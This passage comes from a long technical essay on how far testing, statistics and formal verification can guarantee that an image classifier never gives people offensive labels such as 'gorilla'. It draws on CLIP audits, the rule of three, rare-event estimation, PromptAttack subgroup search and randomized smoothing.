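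| No failure in a stated set | True, but covers only inputs in the set | True, but covers only inputs in the set | True, but covers only inputs in the set |
| No failure on any input | Rules out the failure | Rules out the failure | Rules out the failure |

How to classify the concert photo depends on what it is compared with. Compared with everything users uploaded in 2015, it was a rare photo from the usual source, but it came from a different source than the web images that trained Google's earlier tagger. So anyone who makes a claim about "photos like those we tested" needs to say which photos those were.

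### The trivial guarantee

There is one easy way to make the every-input claim. A classifier can show only labels on its list, so $S(x)$ is always a subset of $L$. If "gorilla" isn't in $L$, then

$$\text{“gorilla”} \notin S(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

The proof doesn't depend on test photos, knowledge of the network or assumptions about who uploads what, so it holds even for rare photos, changed photo sources and determined attackers. Blocking the label in the finished product has the same effect, provided the block works as intended. Anyone can therefore guarantee that a classifier will never predict a word they can list.

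But removing a label rules out only the forbidden pairs that contain it. Suppose the classifier also has the label "ape", and the concert photo scores 0.84 for it, above the threshold of 0.8. With "gorilla" removed, the app shows "ape". Someone can remove "ape" and "chimpanzee" too, but the app can still label a photo of wedding clothes "costume" until somebody thinks to remove that label.

One could go further and remove every label that appears in any forbidden pair. That would remove "dog" and "nurse", and might eventually leave no labels at all. Brown and colleagues faced the same problem in their contest, since a classifier that always declines to answer makes no mistakes. They required every entry to classify at least 80 percent of a set of ordinary bird and bicycle images correctly. A guarantee against offence needs a similar condition, because otherwise an app with no labels would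 satisfy it.

### What a guarantee for the remaining labels requires

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) says that a formal proof about a system starts from a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. After training, engineers have the exact calculations the tagger performs. To prove that it never uses its remaining labels offensively, they would also need a specification of what is offensive, a description of the inputs, and a method that covers all of them.

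It is unclear whether anyone can write the specification. Seshia and colleagues raise a similar question about a car's vision module that has to tell humans from other objects. They suggest specifying the whole car instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from everything around it. This wouldn't work for a photo app, because the label on the screen is the behaviour of the whole system. The broad rule against animal labels on photos of people could serve as a partial specification, but it depends on what counts as a photo that contains a person.

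That leads to the description of the inputs. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, write the problem for image systems as

$$\forall x \in \,?, \quad \Phi?\,(f(x))$$

where $f$ is the trained program, $\Phi$ is the property, and the question marks stand for things nobody can state. Their example is a car that must avoid all pedestrians. There is no exact description of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, and a program that could find every pedestrian without error would already have solved the problem. The same circle appears in a photo app. A perfect test for "contains a person" would make the gorilla error easy to prevent, but the app confused a person with an animal in the first place.

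Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose proving things about simulated images. The simulator draws each image from a list of settings, so the settings record whether a person is present. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied a related idea to emergency braking in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They trained a small image generator whose settings are physical quantities and analysed it together with the program that controls the brakes. For over 80 percent of the starting conditions in the colour version of the task, they could determine whether the system was safe. The result applies to a real car only as far as the generated images match those from its camera. For a photo app, the generator would have to produce everything that people photograph, which is a much larger job than generating a road with an obstacle on it.

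The last requirement is a method that covers every input in the description, including those nobody has seen. Such methods exist for some neural networks. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite one that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, for which researchers proved several safety properties. Its inputs are a few quantities with clear meanings, such as the position of another aircraft. A photo is millions of numbers, none of which means anything alone. For inputs like these, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, report that research has concentrated on showing that small changes to a given input leave the answer the same:

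$$\forall x', \quad \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \implies f(x) = f(x')$$

Here $x$ is a known photo, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the altered photo $x'$ may differ from it. Covering every photo users might upload would take a great many such neighbourhoods, each around a known photo. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot saw no way to list all the starting points $x$, because "we cannot imagine all future naturally occurring inputs".

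## What testing has found and what a clean test proves

Testers can run a classifier on thousands of photos of people and count the offensive labels. Published counts for image models since 2021 range from none to nearly nine in ten photos. Some of that range reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from how the testers set up the count.

### OpenAI's test of CLIP

The best-known count is in Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures from the web and the text that accompanied them. It has an open vocabulary, meaning that it can match images to any words a user types, with no fixed list of labels. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each phrase, such as "a photo of a gorilla". The similarity $c_k$ between the image and label $k$ is a number between −1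 and 1. To choose among labels, testers usually turn the similarities into scores that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{100\,c_k}}{\sum_j e^{100\,c_j}}$$

A tagger of the 2015 kind can give every label a low score and show nothing, but this formula scores labels relative to one another, so one always ranks highest, even if none fits. It also turns small differences in similarity into large differences in score. If the only labels are "human being", with a similarity of 0.25, and "gorilla", with 0.27, their scores are 0.12 and 0.88.

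Agarwal and colleagues ran CLIP on 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photos balanced by race, gender and age. The list had 14 labels for people, one for men and one for women in each of FairFace's seven race categories. To these they added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP gave 4.9 percent of the pictures a non-human label. The breakdown by race, in percent of pictures, was:

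| FairFace category | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 |

CLIP gave non-human labels to pictures of Black people at nearly twice the rate of the next-highest group. But it gave crime labels most often to pictures of White and Indian people, so a tester who had checked only those labels would have concluded that CLIP treated Black people better than White people.

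The classifier also gave about 14 percent of people aged 20 or under a non-human label, and about 18 percent a crime label. When the testers added the label "child" and reran the test, the share of 3-to-9-year-olds given either kind of harmful label fell from 35.0 to 4.3 percent. The share fell from 29.5 to 14.7 percent among 10-to-19-year-olds and hardly changed among people in their twenties.

The photos and the network were the same in both runs. The formula explains how a single word can make such a difference. Suppose the photo in the example above shows a six-year-old, and "child" has a similarity of 0.29. Adding "child" to the list cuts the score for "gorilla" from 0.88 to 0.12, although the photo's similarity to "a photo of a gorilla" hasn't changed. So a failure rate for CLIP applies to the model together with a particular list of labels. Since users write the lists, OpenAI can't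 test them all before release.

Test results also depend on the threshold, the score a label must pass to be kept. Agarwal and colleagues used CLIP to label pictures of members of the US Congress. With the threshold at 4 percent, the highest-scoring labels were "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5 percent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. These stereotypes were in the model at both thresholds, but the higher one kept them out of the results.

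Goyal and colleagues measured the same effect on conventional classifiers. As they raised the threshold, the share of face photos with a harmful label fell towards zero, but correct labels such as "people" also disappeared. A low threshold was enough to suppress harmful labels in models trained on unlabelled pictures, but models trained on labelled pictures or hashtags needed a higher one.

### Why later audits disagree

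Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported the highest rates for animal labels in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*. They tested several versions of CLIP and a newer model, BLIP-2, on faces cropped from videos of more than 5,500 people in seven countries. On average, the models produced a harmful result for 72.9 percent of the faces with the darkest skin and 21.6 percent of those with lighter skin.

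These figures depend heavily on what counts as a harmful result. The possible labels were ImageNet's 1,000 standard labels plus "people" and "face". Twenty counted as harmful: 18 apes and monkeys, "pig" and "cockroach". A result was harmful if at least three of the model's top five labels were among those twenty. But only two of the possible labels plainly mean a person, so a model could rank "face" first and "people" second and still fail the test because its next three labels were monkeys, even though an app that showed only the top label would have shown "face".

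The rule therefore overstates how often a product would insult someone. It doesn't explain the gap between skin tones, because the same rule applied to everyone. BLIP-2's rates were below average, at 44.5 percent for the darkest skin and 6.7 percent for lighter skin, but the ratio between them was higher. BLIP-2 also scores better on standard accuracy tests, so progress on those tests had not closed the gap.

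At the other extreme, *DINOv2* (2023), which describes an image network from Meta, reports animal labels at a rate of 0.0 percent in every group by gender, skin tone and age. The test used 2,955 face images from an earlier collection of the same kind. It also covered the top five labels, but ignored any with a probability below 0.1, which removes most stray monkey labels. Two pictures got a crime label because bars in the background looked like those of a prison. *DataComp* (2023) repeats OpenAI's FairFace test on models trained on filtered web pictures, and finds non-human labels on at most 0.1 percent of any group.

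Several audits have used the Chicago Face Dataset, which has portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts under controlled lighting. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports that OpenAI's CLIP gave nearly 87 percent of these portraits one of the seven insulting labels from the FairFace test, most often "suspicious person". This looks far worse than OpenAI's own result, probably mainly because the list had only one harmless label, "human being", instead of 14 that named a gender and a race. People rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so CLIP tends to give that label a low score.

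Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, used the same portraits and the same eight labels to ask what more training data does. They compared 14 open models built like CLIP, some trained on 400 million pictures and some on 2 billion. The scores for "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan" were close to zero in all of them. (One sentence in the results says that the models did choose these labels, but it contradicts the scores beside it.)

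In the largest type of model, the share of Black men labeled "criminal" rose from 12 to 77 percent with the larger dataset, and the share of White men rose from 8 to 61 percent. In the two smaller types, the share of Black men given that label fell from 89 to 49 percent and from 99 to 80 percent. Birhane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers, since replacing "human being" with a synonym could reverse the result.

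A plausible reason the animal labels faded and "criminal" didn't is that the errors have different causes. Confusing a person with an ape is a visual mistake, which a network makes less often as it is trained on more images of people and apes. An association between Black people and crime may be in the training data itself, in which case more data of the same kind would strengthen it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to mark nearly 200 million people in the smaller of the two datasets. They found that people who looked Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related content more often than expected by chance.

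When testers used a sensible threshold or label list, the later models they checked gave animal labels to between 0 and 0.1 percent of clear, upright portraits, compared with CLIP's 4.9 percent in 2021. These results show real progress on the 2015 error, but only for easy photos.

Mithila (2026), in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, gives a small example of a harder test. Google's Gemma-3, a model that describes pictures in words, described an elderly man as a proboscis monkey when his portrait was on its side and as a gorilla when it was upside down. One portrait in a master's thesis can't show how often such errors occur, but it does show that a fairly recent model can still make the old mistake. Rotated images can also come up in ordinary use, because people take photos with the phone sideways.

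Newer audits mostly no longer test fixed labels. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models that answer questions about images, giving each more than 100,000 pairs of a face picture and a question. Many of the questions, such as what qualifications a person had or whether they were a threat, could not be answered from the picture. The worst model answered 99 percent of these anyway. The differences between demographic groups were small in absolute terms, but Khazaie and colleagues point out that a model can have small differences because it treats every group badly.

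### The rule of three

A result of 0.0 percent is the best that a test can give, and it is easy to read too much into it. Let $p$ be the probability that a photo from the usual source gets an offensive label. If testers draw $n$ photos independently from that source, the chance that they see no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that a clean result leaves open, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is the one at which a clean result would still happen 5 percent of the time:

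$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A classifier whose failure rate is above $3/n$ has less than a 5 percent chance of passing such a test. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

For the 2,955 faces in *DINOv2*, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.10 percent, or about one face in a thousand. The limit is higher for each group because each group is smaller. Goyal and colleagues count 1,329 people with darker skin in the collection, which puts the limit for that group at 0.23 percent, and only 62 people over 70, which puts theirs at nearly 5 percent. So the table's "0.0" for people over 70 doesn't rule out that the network would give an animal label to one in 21 of them.

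Even these limits apply only if the test photos come from the same source as the photos users upload and are independent of each other. Portraits in matching T-shirts don't meet the first condition, and the second is hard to meet because errors in photo collections tend to cluster. In Hazirbas and colleagues' test, 245 of the 5,566 people got a harmful result in every one of their videos. A second video of such a person adds little information to the first. Alciné's folder held more than 80 photos of one friend at one concert, but under the rule of three it is closer to one test than to 80. The safer value for $n$ is the number of different people, or of different people on different occasions.

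### What the rule requires of a photo service

In November 2020 Google put the flow into Google Photos at 28 billion new photos and videos a week. If all of them were photos, that would be about 1.46 trillion a year. To keep the expected number of offensive labels down to one a year, the failure rate can be at most one in 1.46 trillion. Setting $3/n$ equal to that rate gives

$$n = 3 \times 1.46 \text{ trillion} \approx 4.4 \text{ trillion}$$

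clean tests, or three years of uploads. The factor of three doesn't depend on the size of the service. Smaller tests leave room for many more failures:

| Clean independent tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,955 | 1 in 985 | 1.5 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 4.4 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 330 million | 4,400 |
| 4.4 trillion | 1 in 1.46 trillion | 1 |

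These figures are upper limits. A classifier that passed a test of a million photos might fail far less often than 4.4 million times a year, but the test can't show that it does.

Perhaps only photos of people should count, since labels on other photos rarely demean anyone. In the web pictures that Girrbach and colleagues examined, about 29 percent showed a person large enough for their tools to classify. The share in personal albums is probably higher. If it is half, the service receives 0.73 trillion relevant photos a year and needs 2.2 trillion clean tests on photos of people. That is half as many tests as when every photo counts, but still three times the number of relevant photos uploaded in a year.

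Testers could narrow their tests further, to only the photos at risk of an offensive prediction. If those made up 1 percent of uploads, 44 billion clean tests on photos of that kind would be enough. But testers would have to know beforehand that no other photo could fail, and they would need a reliable way to pick out the risky ones.

A large company could easily afford the human labour needed to test a single label. To find out whether a tagger misuses "gorilla", people need to inspect only the photos that got that label. If one photo in a million gets it, 4.4 trillion tests leave 4.4 million photos to inspect. At ten seconds each, this is about six years of work for one person.

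Getting the photos is harder. Google, which stores 9 trillion photos and videos, may be one of very few organisations that could attempt the test, but it would have to let staff look at users' private pictures. It would also have far fewer than 9 trillion independent tests, because people take many shots of the same scene. If engineers retrained the network to fix even one failure, they would have a different classifier and would have to restart the count from zero.

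Even then, only 37 percent of years pass without a failure if failures occur at random at an average of one a year.

### The same limit in safety-critical software

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested photo taggers. A common target for flight-critical systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that testing can't establish rates this low.

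Butler and Finelli also argued that combining several safeguards doesn't remove the need for long testing, because nobody can establish that the safeguards fail independently without testing the combination for about as long as it would take to measure its failure rate directly. Suppose a tagger insults someone on one photo in a million, and a separate check misses one insult in a million. Testers could confirm each rate separately with a few million tests. If the two fail independently, an insult gets through only once in a trillion photos, but the separate tests don't show whether they do. Google's first repair in 2015 probably relied on a face detector as one such safeguard. A photo too dim for the detector to find a face also gives the classifier less information, so the two would tend to fail together.

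Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect if that person began with no opinion about the failure rate. Treating all rates as equally plausible at the start, the chance of getting through another $s$ years after $t$ clean years is

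$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After one year without an offensive prediction, the chance of a second is one half. To be 95 percent sure that the next year will be clean, it takes 19 clean years first. For a photo service with constant traffic, those 19 years would cover about 28 trillion photos.

An engineer with prior evidence about a program, such as exact knowledge of how it works or a proof about it, need not consider a high failure rate as plausible as a low one. Littlewood and Strigini argued that this evidence has to come from somewhere other than the clean test record, and that when the target failure rate is extremely low, most of the confidence has to come from that evidence.

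### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Random testing is slow because most photos are easy to classify. Testers can instead look where they expect errors. Journalists at AlgorithmWatch did this by hand. They took pictures of cartoon characters, darkened the skin with an overlay, and ran both versions through Google's labelling service. In most cases, the overlay alone changed the label from a human to an animal.

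Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, automated this kind of search. Their method, PromptAttack, uses a program that draws pictures from text to create people whom an ordinary test set might not include. In one experiment they looked for people whom a classifier would label "ape":

1. They chose the correct label, "homo", and the one to look for, "ape". Both are in the full ImageNet list.
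2. They listed five features of a photo and the values each could take: 3 for age, 3 for gender, 10 for region of origin, 9 for hair and 15 for background. This gives $3 \times 3 \times 10 \times 9 \times 15 = 12{,}150$ possible descriptions, or subgroups.
3. They selected 1,371 of these so that, for any three features, every combination of values appeared at least once. Region, hair and background alone have 1,350 combinations, so a much smaller selection would have been impossible.
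4. For each selected description, the image generator Stable Diffusion drew 16 pictures, making 21,936 in all.
5. They ran the classifier on the pictures and ranked the descriptions by the median score for "ape".
6. For a description near the top, they generated 1,000 pictures and counted the labels.

For most subgroups, the classifier predicted "homo". For old African men with long hair, it labelled up to 25 percent of the pictures "ape". The median score for "ape" in that subgroup was 0.44, compared with about 0.0003 in the safest subgroups.

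A test on randomly chosen photos could easily miss this. If old African men with long hair appeared in one test photo in 100,000, a test of 10,000 photos would have about a 90 percent chance of containing none. PromptAttack uses 16 pictures for each group, including this one.

The 25 percent figure applies to a hypothetical classifier with two labels. Metzen and colleagues compared only the scores for "homo" and "ape" and ignored the thousands of other labels, some of which may have scored higher than both. A photo app built on the same network might have shown "beard" or "garden" instead.

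The errors may also come from flaws in the generated pictures, since a badly drawn person might really look like an ape. The experiment on people doesn't rule this out, but in a parallel experiment on vehicles, one error also occurred with real photos. The search found that classifiers tended to label a small orange minivan, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, as a snowplow. The researchers then collected 16 real photos that matched the description, and the classifiers labelled between 6 and 8 of them as snowplows.

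The minivan also shows why the search covers combinations. Changing only the colour, only the view or only the background caused no trouble for one of the classifiers, but with all the changes together, it labelled 300 of 1,000 pictures "snowplow". A tester who varied one feature at a time, as the journalists did with skin colour, would have missed this failure.

A PromptAttack run that finds no failures proves much less than a run that finds one. If all 16 pictures of a subgroup come back clean, the failure rate in that subgroup could still be as high as about 17 percent. Ranking by the median also hides errors that affect a minority of the pictures. If two of the 16 score 0.99 for "ape" and the rest score near zero, the median is also near zero. And since the test covers only 11 percent of the descriptions, it will usually miss an error that requires one exact combination of all five features.

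The errors also differ between networks, so a company that replaces its classifier has to run the search again. In a larger network of the same design, nearly all of the worst subgroups were Arab women, most of them young, and old African men did not appear among the ten worst.

The most important limit is that people still choose the features. Metzen and colleagues didn't include lighting, blur, distance from the camera or rotation. These are the features most likely to matter for a dim snapshot at a concert, and rotation caused Gemma-3's error. Adding lighting with five values would have increased the full list fivefold, to 60,750 descriptions, but the minimum needed to cover every combination of three features would still have been 1,350. Because an extra feature requires so little additional testing, the gaps in the search depend mainly on which features the testers think to include.

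Two further gaps come from the generator. Some kinds of photo are hard to describe in words, such as those with a particular arrangement of people. And if the generator can't draw a certain group properly, perhaps because few of its training pictures showed that group, the search will miss failures that affect them.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

PromptAttack can find a subgroup with a high failure rate, but it doesn't tell a company how many insults to expect, because it doesn't measure how common the subgroup is. Importance sampling combines the two. Testers deliberately draw too many risky inputs, and then count each failure for less, in proportion to how much they oversampled it. If $P(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in normal use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, the failure rate is

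$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose dim close-ups at concerts make up one upload in ten million, and testers make them half of a 1,000-photo test. Each failure among them then counts for $10^{-7}/0.5$, or $2 \times 10^{-7}$. If 100 of them fail and nothing else does, the estimated rate is $2 \times 10^{-8}$, or about 29,000 failures a year at Google's 2020 volume. A random test would need about 50 million photos to expect even one.

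*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods of this kind on small language models. The task was to estimate how likely each model was to produce a particular word-piece on random input, using word-pieces whose probability was between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton could check the estimates because the models were small enough to run on about four billion inputs. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Another family of methods, which fits a simple statistical model to the network's internal numbers, did less well but still beat plain sampling.

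Importance sampling requires knowing $P(x)$, the probability of each input. Wu and Hilton had a formula for it because they had defined the random input themselves. Nobody has a formula for the probability that a user uploads a given photo, so a photo service would have to estimate how common each kind of photo is. The test also has to reach every kind of failure. If the sample includes no photos of people in carnival masks, failures on those photos add nothing to the estimate, however common they are in use.

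The other family of methods estimates the failure rate without searching for failures. A classifier computes a total for each label and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of the method, testers assume that the totals follow a bell curve and calculate how much of the curve lies beyond the point of failure. For a tagger with a threshold of 0.8, that point is a total of 1.39. If the totals for "gorilla" on photos of people average −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the estimated failure rate is about six in a billion, or 9,000 failures a year if it applied to all uploads. If the true standard deviation is 1.8, the figure is about 180 a year. A 10 percent error in the standard deviation therefore changes the estimate fiftyfold, and real totals may not follow a bell curve that far from the average.

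*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones and colleagues, concentrates on the extreme cases instead. For each query in a test, the researchers estimate the probability $p$ that the model produces a harmful answer. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which is higher for riskier queries, and look at how quickly the highest scores thin out. Statistical theory about extremes suggests that, far enough out, the logarithm of the share of queries above a level $t$ falls along a straight line:

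$$\ln \Pr[\psi > t] \approx a - b\,t$$

A line fitted to the riskiest queries in a test can be extended to estimate how risky the worst query would be among a much larger number. These forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test contained.

The same idea applies to the tagger. Suppose that in a clean test on a million photos of people, one photo in 10,000 has a total for "gorilla" above −4, and one in 100,000 has a total above −3. Each increase of 1 in the total makes such photos ten times rarer. If this continues up to 1.39, the total needed for the label, about four photos in ten billion will get it, or about 600 failures a year across 1.46 trillion uploads. With the same million photos, the rule of three gives only an upper limit of 4.4 million failures a year.

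The improvement comes entirely from assuming that the pattern continues. Going from a million test photos to a year's uploads extends the line by a factor of about 1.5 million, while the published forecasts extended it by a factor of about a thousand. The pattern may not continue if some kind of photo behaves differently from the rest. Suppose one upload in ten million is a dim close-up with a total of 2, enough for the app to show "gorilla". The million-photo test has a 90 percent chance of containing none of these. If it contains none, the line looks just as straight and the forecast is still 600, but the actual number of failures would be about 146,000 a year.

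## What can be proved about a trained classifier

Unlike a test, a proof can cover more photos than anyone could run through a classifier, including photos nobody has taken yet. As Goodfellow and Papernot describe the difference, a tester who finds $n$ failures knows that the classifier has at least $n$, but an engineer who wants security needs to know that it has at most $n$.

Formal verification means proving a statement about a trained network's output for every input in a stated set. This is possible because the network is a calculation and its engineers know every number in it. For image classifiers, the set is nearly always a small neighbourhood around a photo with a known label, and the engineer tries to prove that the classifier gives every image in it the same label.

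### How a verifier works

A toy network shows the method. It has two inputs, two intermediate units and one label:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad z = h_1 + h_2 - 0.3$$

The app shows the label if $z$ is above zero. For the known photo, both inputs are 0.5, so $z$ is −0.3 and the label doesn't appear. The engineer wants to prove that the label still doesn't appear when each input is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

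The verifier first computes bounds. The difference between the inputs lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each unit is at most 0.2 and $z$ is at most 0.1. That bound is above zero, so it isn't enough for the proof. It is too loose because the two units can't both be positive. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero and $z$ is at most −0.1. The other case gives the same limit, which completes the proof.

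This method is called branch and bound. Real verifiers compute much tighter bounds, but every split still doubles the number of cases, so a network with 100 units that need splitting could require $2^{100}$ cases. A verifier therefore either finds a proof, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

### How large a network the tools can handle

The first verifier for neural networks, from 2010, worked on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units, according to Goodfellow and Papernot. An annual competition now tracks how far the tools have come. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, compare seven tools on 25 sets of problems. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on five of the sets:

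| Problem set | Adjustable numbers in the network | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, 10 labels | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Small photos, 100 labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small photos, 200 labels | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
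| VGG16, full-size photos | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The aircraft problems show the most progress. When researchers first posed them, solving one took anywhere from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

VGG16, in the last row, is a real photo classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, but its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, so some are far easier than others. The vision transformers are a better indication of the difficulty. Transformers are a common design in current image models, but these had only two or three layers and were right on about 60 percent of ordinary test photos. The winning tool still left 75 of 200 problems undecided, though each pixel value could change by at most one grey level out of 255.

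The figures in the middle three rows measure how tools perform on hard cases, because the designers of those sets removed photos that a simple method could already handle. They don't give certified accuracy, which is the share of test photos whose label is both correct and proved stable.

Some of the competition's problems involve changes that could happen in ordinary use, but these changes are tiny too. In one set of 100 problems, the task is to determine whether a classifier gives an indoor object the same label when the camera moves. The winner proved that it does in 94 of them, for movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

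The verifiers make mistakes too. In one set of 50 false statements with well-hidden counterexamples, one tool "proved" 12 and another "proved" 18. The winner, whose own team had designed the set, found all 50 counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one computer and failed on another, because the machines rounded the same calculation differently. On the photos with 100 labels, a tool called NNV declared 190 of 200 statements proved. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, 19 of those declarations counted as wrong. A company that proves something about its tagger would have to make sure the proof also covers the rounding on its users' phones.

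Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced similar procedures for the next round, with results due in Lisbon in late July.

### Randomized smoothing

Another approach avoids analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier around an existing one:

1. Scale the photo's values to run from 0 to 1.
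2. Make many copies of the photo and add random noise to every value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Run the original classifier on each noisy copy.
4. Return the most common label, or decline to answer if the vote is too close.

Let $p$ be a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. If $p$ is above one half, the new classifier's label provably stays the same for every change to the photo smaller than

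$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve below $z$ standard deviations, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. $R$ is the certified radius.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 99 percent of the noisy copies get the same label. $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326, so the radius is 1.163. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all of them change equally, each can move by

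$$\frac{1.163}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0030$$

of the full range, or 0.76 of a grey level. The certificate covers no larger even change than that. It does cover a change to a single value from black to white, because that has a size of 1.

The proof works by finding the worst case. Changing the photo shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The most damaging arrangement puts every copy with a different label on the far side of a flat plane, directly in the path of the shift. Even then, a shift of size $d$ can't reduce the winning label's share below

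$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a change of 0.5 could cut the share from 99 to 91 percent, and cutting it to 50 percent takes a change of 1.163. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from $p$ alone.

Since the theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, it works for networks of any size. But the certificate applies only to the new classifier, and that classifier is less accurate because it has to recognise photos through heavy noise. On ImageNet's 1,000 standard labels, Cohen and colleagues measured:

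| Certified radius | Even change to every value, in grey levels | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.97 | 12% | 44% |

These results date from 2019, but part of the limit is mathematical. The share $p$ is an estimate, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photo to be 99.9 percent confident in each certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.8 times $\sigma$. For a $\sigma$ of 0.5, that is a change of 1.25 grey levels spread evenly across the photo. More noise raises the maximum radius but lowers accuracy.

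Certifying one photo took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. At that speed, certifying the 28 billion items that Google Photos received each week in 2020 would have required about five million cards running continuously. Labelling without a certificate was much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 noisy copies.

### Why a certificate does not rule out an insult

A certificate proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If a smoothed tagger had labeled 99 percent of the noisy copies of Alciné's concert photo "gorilla", the formula would have certified that label within a radius of 1.16. Researchers therefore count only the certificates for correct labels. This requires knowing the correct label, which is recorded for a test set but not for a photo that a user has just uploaded.

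Google could not have relied on the neighbourhoods of correctly labelled test photos to cover the concert photo, because those neighbourhoods are far too small. Making a whole photo one grey level brighter is a change of size 1.52, already outside the radius in the example. Two shots taken a moment apart usually differ by much more. If a tenth of the values change by 50 grey levels, the second shot is 24 away from the first, or about 20 times the radius. A photo of a different person at a different concert would be even further away.

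Covering every possible image by adding more test photos is not practical. A volume calculation shows that covering all images of 224 by 224 pixels would take at least $10^{287{,}000}$ neighbourhoods of radius 1.163. Real photos of people occupy only a tiny part of that space and would need fewer, but nobody can say how many without first describing that part.

Goodfellow and Papernot note that researchers choose small neighbourhoods because people agree that everything inside them should get the same label. The set of all photos that should be labelled "person" is much larger and has an irregular shape. An engineer who wants to rule out the gorilla error needs a proof about that whole set, but there is no formula over pixels that defines "a photo of a person".

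Some of the competition's problems replace the neighbourhood with a set of images that another network can generate. In one group, a generator with five inputs produces road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly. Three tools settled all 21 problems, proving 9 and finding counterexamples to 12. In another group, the generator slants a handwritten digit, and the best tools proved 65 of 72 statements. Each proof covers only a small range of the generator's settings.

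### Protecting only one class

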